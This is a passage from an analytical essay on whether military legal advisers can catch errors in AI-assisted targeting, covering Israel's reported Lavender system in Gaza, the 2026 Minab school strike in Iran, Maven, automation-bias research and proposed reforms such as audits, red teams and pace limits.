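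A third tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly told operators when a marked person had entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with that function but could not confirm other technical details. The organisation considers phone location data too inaccurate to establish that someone is in a specific place. Location errors compound identification errors. If the army is right about 90 per cent of the people on a list, and 80 per cent of those people are at home when their phones appear to be, an operative will be there in only 72 per cent of strikes.

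### The army's account

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this description. In a response to The Guardian, it called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's own additional restrictions.

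Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence from the army. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 discussed a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The army might answer that the tool only suggests people for analysts to investigate.

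Elliott thinks the two accounts largely fit together, because the army describes how the process should work and the intelligence officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He also notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. This seems the most plausible reading, but it relies on unverified accounts from unnamed sources, as Fortune (2024) cautioned. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

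The officers' claims mostly concern analysts, and much less is public about the lawyers. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe the software as a very preliminary stage and say that legal advisers and senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". Elliott reports Mimran's claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and send it back. A published defence of the army's procedures makes the stronger claim that legal advisers verify the factual assertions about a target as well as the lawfulness of attacking it.

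If that is accurate, Israeli legal advisers have a broader task than American doctrine usually gives American ones. But "verify" could mean anything from asking an analyst one question to examining the intercepts, and an adviser whose package contained only an analyst's confirmation would have had little to verify. The statement also describes a procedure without giving results. The number of targets the army's lawyers had returned because they doubted the facts would be much stronger evidence, if the army published it.

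Elliott doubts that the lawyers had enough time. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that at most 50 lawyers worked in rotating shifts, and Elliott guesses from this that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any moment. If they reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target. That is far more than 20 seconds and allows several questions, but it leaves little time to wait for new intelligence or consider the harm to neighbours. Because the number of lawyers is a guess and the army had identified some of the targets before the war, the calculation shows that the review was under pressure but doesn't establish that it failed.

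Cox, a former judge advocate, replied to Elliott that lawyers do not need to review every file and cannot always do so in a large war. Cox had taken part in thousands of reviews and very often found concerns that somebody without specialist experience would have missed. Cox believes that on several occasions raising them prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. This is useful evidence that lawyers catch errors, but it comes from the later years of the war in Afghanistan, when there were far fewer targets to review.

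### Findings since 2025

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful, separately from the review of each target. In more recent work, Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the problem is mostly how forces use them. A database that helps analysts decide whom to investigate may be lawful, but its reviewers may never consider what would happen if officers treated its output as a decision. Assaad and Dorsey cite the American system Maven as an example of such a change, since it began as a tool for analysing video and operators later adapted it for targeting. They recommend a new review when a system's function changes.

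In September 2026, Abraham and Szor (2026) published more testimony in *‘NAZA’*, which introduces a documentary of the same name. The title is the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and report that in many cases the person the army meant to kill turned out not to be in the building. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the witnesses said that AI systems picked out suspected low-ranking members of Hamas and that staff used hacked phones to locate them.

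The film adds witnesses, but Abraham made both it and the 2024 investigation, and had published some of the same testimony in earlier articles, so the film is not an independent check on the investigation. Rehak's account of the data behind Lavender also relies on journalists' work. As with the informant and the phone records, several publications drawing on the same officers should count for less than the same number of separate sources. The 2023 presentation is valuable because it came from the army.

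The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* defends the army by pointing out that calculating collateral damage is not evidence of targeting civilians. It cites Abraham's own 2024 investigation, which described strikes as "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after a person had checked the target. This is a fair point about the calculation's purpose, but, as with the phone repairer, the examination does not check the target's identity.

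In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026), who accuses Israel of genocide, argues that software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army reported 15,000. Such pressure could lead officers to lower a threshold or shorten a check, though the figures alone do not show that it did.

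One part of Ben Daniel's argument holds whatever Israel's intentions were. Lawyers review attacks one at a time, which doesn't reveal how often the target list is wrong. If one name in ten is wrong, the target packages may all look equally convincing, even to an adviser who has reviewed a hundred of them. To find the error rate, somebody has to investigate a random sample and give the lawyers the result, then do so again whenever the data or the threshold changes.

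American forces have since worked at a similar pace or faster. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in recent operations, or 52 an hour. They also cite a Department of Defense ambition to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At that rate, ten lawyers would have 36 seconds for each target. Giving each target the 17 minutes in Elliott's example would require about 278 lawyers on duty at once.

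The best-known accuracy figures for Maven predate the version that American forces used against Iran in 2026. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that the system correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures measure object recognition, so they are of little use in judging whether software can tell a fighter from a phone repairer, or a rocket store from a flour merchant's warehouse. A lawyer advising on a target identified by the current version would need current figures for that type of target and the conditions in which it was identified.

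The newer version also uses Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that language models can present inaccurate information confidently and in fluent prose. A drafted justification could save a lawyer time, but it should not count as a second opinion on the facts. If the software drafted one for the phone repairer, his package would contain a label, an analyst's confirmation and a well-written legal argument, all based on the same phone records.

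## What does the Minab school strike show about legal review?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed its building as part of that base. The building should have been easier to verify than the people on Lavender's lists, because it stays in one place and a satellite can photograph it. Nobody has published what a legal adviser saw or wrote about the target, if one reviewed it at all. But journalists have learned enough about the records to suggest what a lawyer might have found by asking about them.

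### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building had disappeared, and it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were officials involved in the military's unreleased inquiry. According to Bloomberg, an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings.

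At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As before the Belgrade bombing, the correct information existed but never reached the database. The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target.

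The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, sent US Central Command (CENTCOM) data with a code marking the building as military. CENTCOM officers then used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with newer images from another agency, according to The New York Times. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

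The staff had at least a general warning. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours.

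Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Of those pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports describe a girls' school. The conflict monitoring group Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, and Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

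The number of missiles is also uncertain. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Joseph Orenstein, in a legal analysis for Just Security, counts three strikes. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school. The number matters legally because someone might have had time between impacts to recognise the mistake and stop the later missiles, unless the staff had programmed them all in advance.

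### Did Maven cause the mistake?

In March, officials mostly blamed people. Investigators had looked at AI models and other data-processing programs, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar account from sources, who said the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. They said a fixed base would probably have come from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

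By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing a larger role for software, listing over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The IBTimes UK headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than these findings, since the article's own summary lists Maven as one of several contributors.

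Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Erfan interprets this as a fix for the gap that investigators found. A later improvement is weak evidence of earlier fault, and American courts generally do not accept such improvements as proof of negligence, but this one suggests that such a check was technically possible. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), thought AI was unlikely to be the primary cause. Bo also said that systems like Maven already had functions for flagging how recent their data are, and that failing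 to configure them properly could itself breach the duty to take precautions.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The officials who spoke in March explained where the false label came from, and it had been in the database for years. Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody removed it before the strike. In March, Orenstein raised the possibility that software had passed on the old classification and made it look better supported by analysis than it was. If CENTCOM's staff trusted Maven to catch old data, and Palantir considered that the staff's job, then nobody was actually checking for old data.

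There is no public evidence that AI proposed the school as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers find points of interest. Neither claim shows how the school reached the strike list.

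### The team that might have checked

Bloomberg reported that cuts Hegseth ordered across the department had reduced CENTCOM's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the centre's work updating no-strike lists. A Lawfare article argues that failing to keep those lists current could itself violate the law of armed conflict.

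The cuts removed a possible check but did not cause the mistake. The analyst's note had gone unread since 2019, and Bryant says it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date. Each member of a team of ten would have had about 100 first-day targets, so the team might still have missed the school. But a legal adviser uneasy about an old record would have had more colleagues to ask for help.

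### An inquiry nobody has published

Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official replied that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace that stage. Another source said the two could have run at the same time.

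The general reportedly submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM kept them for further examination. The official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved possible missteps at several levels. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November. Most of what the public knows about its contents therefore comes from unnamed officials, and President Trump has questioned whether the United States carried out the strike.

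The delay also affects later strikes. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although the information could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes in the continuing attacks on Iran. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks the biggest risk with AI is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

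### What did a lawyer review?

Two accounts mention military lawyers, but both describe normal procedure and neither contains evidence about this target. Albergotti describes CENTCOM's long-standing target list as "subject to scrutiny by military lawyers". Orenstein explains that American doctrine places judge advocates in the targeting process at each level of command to confirm that proposed targets are lawful. A lawyer may well have reviewed the Minab compound, but it is not publicly known when any review took place or what was in the target folder.

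CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, according to The Decoder, but it is also unclear whether anyone requested vetting, the optional check on whether analysts have described a target correctly. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If CENTCOM did request it, the reviewers must have missed the school too.

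The timing of any legal review would matter a great deal. A lawyer might have cleared the whole compound before 2013, when the building was still part of the base. That advice would have been correct at the time but wrong a few years later. A bare "no legal objection" in the file would not have shown that the advice depended on the building having watchtowers and no playground. Or a lawyer might have reviewed the building in February 2026 as one line among hundreds, or staff might have relied on an older clearance without asking for a new one.

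The inquiry could settle this by publishing the date of the legal review and the contents of the folder, but two detailed sets of questions about the strike omit both, along with what a legal adviser saw or advised. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby, the retired Royal Air Force lawyer, proposes 18 key questions for investigators, including which images planners used and whether any doubts reached the people deciding on the attack. Kaine put seven questions to Hegseth, including how analysts report concerns about a target.

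### Would asking for the date have exposed the error?

Orenstein argues that a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have revealed the mistake. This is true almost by definition if the lawyer accepted the classification. The proportionality assessment would also have looked sound, as in the phone repairer's case. Orenstein's claim is less obvious if the lawyer asked when the building was last photographed.

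| Question | Probable answer before the strike | Would it have revealed the school? |
|---|---|---|
| How is the building classified? | As part of a naval base | No |
| When did staff last review the target? | More recently than 2019 | No, and the answer might have reassured the lawyer |
| How old is the newest image in the folder? | About seven years | Only if somebody then obtained a new one |
| What does a new image show? | A sports field, painted walls and separate entrances | Probably, if the analyst looked for signs of civilian use |
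| Does anything outside the target database contradict the label? | An analyst's note from 2019 and public information about a school | Yes, if staff searched for it |

The seven-year figure comes from The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder. An answer of "seven years" would have been a clear warning, since the target was fixed and staff had ample time to examine it. Asking for the date could have prompted intelligence officers to obtain the newer pictures they were already supposed to use.

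But a vaguer question, such as "Is this current?", could easily have led an analyst to give the wrong date. Staff had revalidated the building using old information, so an analyst could honestly have given the date of the latest review when the lawyer needed the date of the evidence.

A newer image might not have been enough either. If the image in the folder was seven years old, it dated from about 2019, after the one in which Bloomberg reported a football pitch and playground markings, so the school may have been visible in the picture staff already had. The analyst who left the note in 2019 recognised the change, but Albergotti describes the changes as subtle and thinks reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. Somebody expecting to see a naval base might take a sports field for a place where sailors exercise. It would have been better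 to ask whether anyone had looked for signs of a school or another civilian use than to ask only for the image's date.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders also knew that much of their intelligence was old, so a lawyer who reported the age of the image would have added little. If hundreds of other targets had equally old images, the date would not have made the school stand out. The lawyer could still have advised the commanders that a label with a warning about its age might not be enough for reasonable certainty. They would then have had to decide whether to delay those strikes until newer images were available.

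Orenstein's claim therefore holds for a lawyer who accepted the label. A lawyer who asked for the date would probably have learned that the evidence was weak, but not that the building was a school. Asking would have prevented the strike only if the commander had then waited for a new image and an analyst had recognised the school in it. The chances of preventing the strike still look better than they were in Belgrade, where satellite images gave no clues to the building's real use.

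### Was there time to verify the target?

Article 57's requirements at Minab depend partly on how much time the attackers had. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with the duty to verify, because the building could not move and commercial satellite images showed its new use. On this view, failing to check was a breach in its own right. Amnesty International UK also considers the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence a serious violation of the duty to take precautions.

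Boothby points out that the long military build-up before the war gave the United States "every incentive and opportunity" to choose its first targets with great care. A partial defence is that, according to Bloomberg, the order for such a large assault came only in the last days of February, so staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars.

A rough calculation supports Boothby. If it takes two minutes to read the date of the newest image in a folder, checking 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, or a little over eight hours for four people. Examining a new image of every target for 15 minutes would take 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. The two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, according to The New York Times. The analysts had other work, and some new images would have taken time to obtain. Even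 so, checking the dates was plainly feasible, and examining new images probably was too, at least for buildings with the oldest records.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the failure to verify was a crime. In March, Orenstein thought a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the known facts, because nobody in the targeting process appeared to know the building was a school. Bo argued that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of recklessness or intent. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible, and the Lawfare article suggests that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

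The debate continued in November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) published *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, which examined whether the available evidence showed a violation of the law. The next day, they addressed American accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

CNN's report about the bypassed warnings could affect this debate. Orenstein doubted that commanders could be held responsible without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN describes were about old data in general, not about a school. A commander who ignored them could have expected some targets to be wrong without knowing which ones. Whether that is recklessness depends partly on how specific the warnings were and how easily the staff could have acted on them. The unpublished inquiry may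 include those details.

Orenstein thinks a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic, because it does not require intent to attack civilians. A prosecutor would have to identify somebody who neglected a duty they knew about or should have known about. That duty might be fairly clear for an analyst responsible for updating the record. A legal adviser would be harder to prosecute, because a lawyer who cleared the building without asking about the image could argue that the joint targeting manual had left that job to somebody else.

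## Would more questioning by lawyers catch more errors?

Lawyers who question a target have to be willing to doubt the answer, which increasingly comes from software. Some experimental research has examined how readily people with military training resist a machine's wrong advice.

### Do trained people correct a machine?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the public group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After answering, most participants received advice from a source described as either an AI or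 a human analyst, and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets switched in about 8 per cent of trials and the public in about 18 per cent.

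Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure may overstate their distrust. The comparison uses 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. Cadets who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

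The results are encouraging but apply only partly to legal review. Cadets judged the aircraft before they saw any advice. A legal adviser usually first hears of the warehouse as an "assessed rocket store" and has no earlier judgment to compare with that label, so lawyers may well do worse. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software raised no alert, as reportedly happened with the old data on the Minab school.

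Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The cadets' response to the descriptions was sensible, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" source was no more accurate than the other. A lawyer who is told that a piece of software is "90 per cent accurate" could be misled in the same way.

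### Writing down the facts

Probably the easiest reform is to require legal advisers to list the facts each opinion depends on. For the warehouse, the adviser might write: "This advice assumes that rockets are in the building. The only report of them is three weeks old, and analysts put the likelihood at 70 per cent." This takes a few minutes and makes it harder for staff to drop the condition from later paperwork. It also helps the next reader see when an old clearance no longer applies.

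Listing assumptions cannot show whether they are true, and the Venezuela operation went ahead even though its lawyers had listed theirs candidly. The main objection to such lists is that lawyers would soon paste the same sentence into every opinion. An expiry condition would help. For example, clearance to strike rockets could lapse unless someone confirms within seven days that they are still there.

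A related proposal is for the target package to show the date and source of each key fact, and whether software produced it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends traceability for all military AI systems. In the phone repairer's case, the package would list "phone records" as the source of both the software's label and the chart of calls, revealing that both relied on the same source. Such entries would also reveal old images and unexplained coordinates.

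Requiring a source and date for each fact in a target's file would take analysts time and require changes to databases. Agencies might worry about exposing informants, but an entry can describe a source as "one informant, saw the crates personally" without naming anyone. Clutter seems a more serious problem, because few people will read forty dated facts before a strike. The requirement should probably cover only the facts that make the target lawful, and the date should be when somebody observed the fact, not when staff last reviewed the file.

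The package also needs terms for certainty that everyone understands in the same way. The Department of Defense's August 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* required the Joint Staff to standardise them. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had included standard terms in its manuals but had not set the confidence levels needed for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not required it to set those levels. The inspector general's office returned to the problem in February 2026 with a classified advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*.

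### Fixed questions and technical training

A fixed set of questions would make it easier for advisers to ask about the facts, because an analyst is less likely to take offence at a question the lawyer has to ask everyone. Devitt (2023) offers a possible model for questions about software, drawing on a checklist for military AI. It covers what data the system uses, what it produces, how people work with it and where they will use it. An adviser's version could add the five questions from the earlier warehouse example, and ask for the system's error rate and the population on which it was measured.

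People learn to answer standard questions by rote. An analyst can simply say yes to "Have you considered civilian use?" but has to think to answer "What would you expect to see if this were a school?" The US military has struggled to agree on standard questions even for use after a strike, when there is more time. The 2022 plan called for minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's 2024 instruction left out those standards.

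Technical training would help lawyers understand the answers, including what a system's accuracy figure measures. The cadets' results don't clearly support such training, even though West Point teaches its students about AI. In the analysis of wrong advice, a cadet's or civilian's measured background in AI did not predict whether they followed the advice. Something else may explain the cadets' advantage, such as military training in general or the kind of people West Point admits.

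A little training might even make lawyers worse. In an earlier survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that the relationship between AI background and automation bias resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. After a two-day course in satellite imagery, a lawyer might start overruling analysts. It would be safer to teach lawyers what evidence can establish and how confidence terms work, and leave image interpretation to specialists.

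### Limiting the pace

Human Rights Watch wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of AI systems within the "cognitive capacities" of their users. Militaries could do this by capping the number of targets each adviser reviews in an hour. A cap would not catch errors by itself, but it would allow time for the other checks to work. If each review took at least ten minutes, 1,000 targets would require at least about 167 hours of lawyers' time, or nearly 17 hours for ten lawyers working at once. Such reviews seem feasible before a planned campaign, but not when a launcher is about to fire.

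Commanders would object that speed also saves lives, because destroyed rockets cannot be fired. Human Rights Watch answers that a force cannot choose a faster method of attack and then use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument is persuasive when the force controls the timetable, but much less so when the enemy does. A cap on files might also encourage staff to put twenty buildings in one file, so the cap would have to count buildings and people instead.

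Current practice is moving toward faster targeting. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested Project ASGARD, a prototype that its promoters said cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. A moratorium would prevent new machine errors, but people could still make mistakes such as recording the wrong location for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

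### Auditing a list

To measure how often a machine-made list is wrong, auditors would pick names at random, investigate each in depth without looking at the software's score, and count the civilians. This fits Wolf's argument that some precautions have to apply to the system as well as to its operator.

The number of cases needed can be surprisingly small. If one name in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one error about 96 per cent of the time:

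1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Showing that a list is good takes more work. If 1 per cent of the names were wrong, auditors would find no errors in a sample of 300 only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an audit of 300 sampled names finds no errors, that is fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the names on the list are wrong. At four hours a name, the audit would take 1,200 hours, or a week's work for 30 analysts. That is a lot of time, but far less than it would take to check all 6,700 people on the invented district's list as carefully.

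The calculation holds only if the auditors can tell who is a civilian. If they rely on the same phone records as the software, they will repeat its mistakes. An audit also does not identify the wrong names outside the sample, and a commander may take a good result as a reason to stop checking, as reportedly happened with Lavender. The force should therefore decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using a list.

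Auditors could also test the reviewers by planting a few files they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers could therefore find it harder to notice the remaining mistakes as software improves, and planted files might keep them alert. The staff would need a very reliable way to stop a planted file from reaching an aircrew.

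### Giving somebody the job of disagreeing

A red team's job is to argue against the target. Under the 2022 plan, each major American command was to develop its own red-teaming procedures. The team would work independently and consider operations from several perspectives, including that of civilians. In Kabul, a red team might have spent the eight hours looking for evidence that the driver was simply at work. This is the most direct remedy for confirmation bias because it gives someone the job of looking for the innocent explanation.

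Red teams can also be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are misidentified, and a red team objects to 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. It would raise 80 justified objections and 180 unjustified ones. Commanders would find that more than two-thirds of the objections were unfounded and might start to ignore them, even though the team had identified most of the mistakes. Commanders may tolerate the 180 false alarms if an objection leads only to another drone flight, but probably not for long if it cancels the strike.

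The team also needs access to new information. A team that had searched the same databases as the original analysts would not have found the Chinese embassy's address. Training the team also costs money. The US Army reopened its red-team school and ran a six-week course in 2023, then stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Staff says that it and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center began exploring training with the University at Albany instead.

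Software that searches for contradictions could do part of a red team's work much faster. It would compare a target's label with other databases, maps, recent images and public information, then report anything that did not fit. It would be well suited to catching errors like the one in Kunduz, where somebody had about a minute to notice that the coordinates matched a hospital. The software would need databases that contain information about civilians. The 2022 plan called for adding this information to the main intelligence databases, including the locations and movements of humanitarian organisations.

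The main danger is that staff will treat the absence of an alert as confirmation. A display could reduce this danger by listing which sources the software searched, how old they were and which ones it could not reach. Staff can also dismiss a correct warning. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. If contradiction software produces many false alarms, staff will have good reason to ignore it.

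### The American attempt to give the work to others

The 2022 plan tried to make checks like these routine military work, done mostly by non-lawyers. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Department of Defense acknowledged that its targeting staff had concentrated on the enemy and put fewer resources into understanding the civilians nearby. The plan therefore called for a civilian environment team at each major command, eventually with four people, such as an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. A lawyer could have asked the urban planner whether a building looked like a school.

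By February 2025, the department had opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hired staff and started a training course. But the programme had weaknesses even before it was cut. Users testing a database for civilian-harm records, due in October 2025, had found serious problems. The inspector general also described slow hiring and a steering committee that did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024.

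In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. The inspector general found that no formal decision had been made by April 2026, but by then many staff had left and the Army had stopped paying for the database. The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

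Senior commanders had not asked for these cuts. Early in 2025, Hegseth polled them on three options: cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that nine chose the 65 per cent cut and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its staff and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Commands tend to defend their own staff, but the warning was also about military effectiveness, since hitting the wrong building does not harm the enemy.

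Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff and should reflect the current leadership's priorities. In July 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. That September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

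It is hard to say how many errors the programme would have prevented. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the previous year, but some of them had helped to build it. InterAction, a coalition of aid organisations, credits earlier, data-informed changes to American operations with a 70 per cent fall in civilian deaths from airstrikes within two years (*Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*). However, deaths can also fall because a force carries out fewer strikes or fights in less populated areas.

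### Should lawyers or analysts do more of the checking?

The best argument for having lawyers question intelligence more is that they are already part of the process. Article 82 requires states to provide legal advisers, who often have direct access to the commander and do not answer to the head of intelligence. Specialist civilian-harm programmes are easier to cut than legal advisers. At a command with one civilian-harm official left, the lawyer may be the only person outside the intelligence staff who reads the target package before the commander does.

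But lawyers may do an analyst's work badly, and they can hold up an urgent strike for no benefit. They may also give false assurance. Suppose the warehouse is 70 per cent likely to hold rockets, and a lawyer who asks a few questions clears 98 per cent of correctly identified targets and 95 per cent of misidentified ones. After the lawyer clears the target, the likelihood that it holds rockets is:

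(0.7 × 0.98) ÷ (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 71 per cent

The clearance has added about one percentage point, but a commander who sees that a careful lawyer has examined the facts may gain far more confidence than that.

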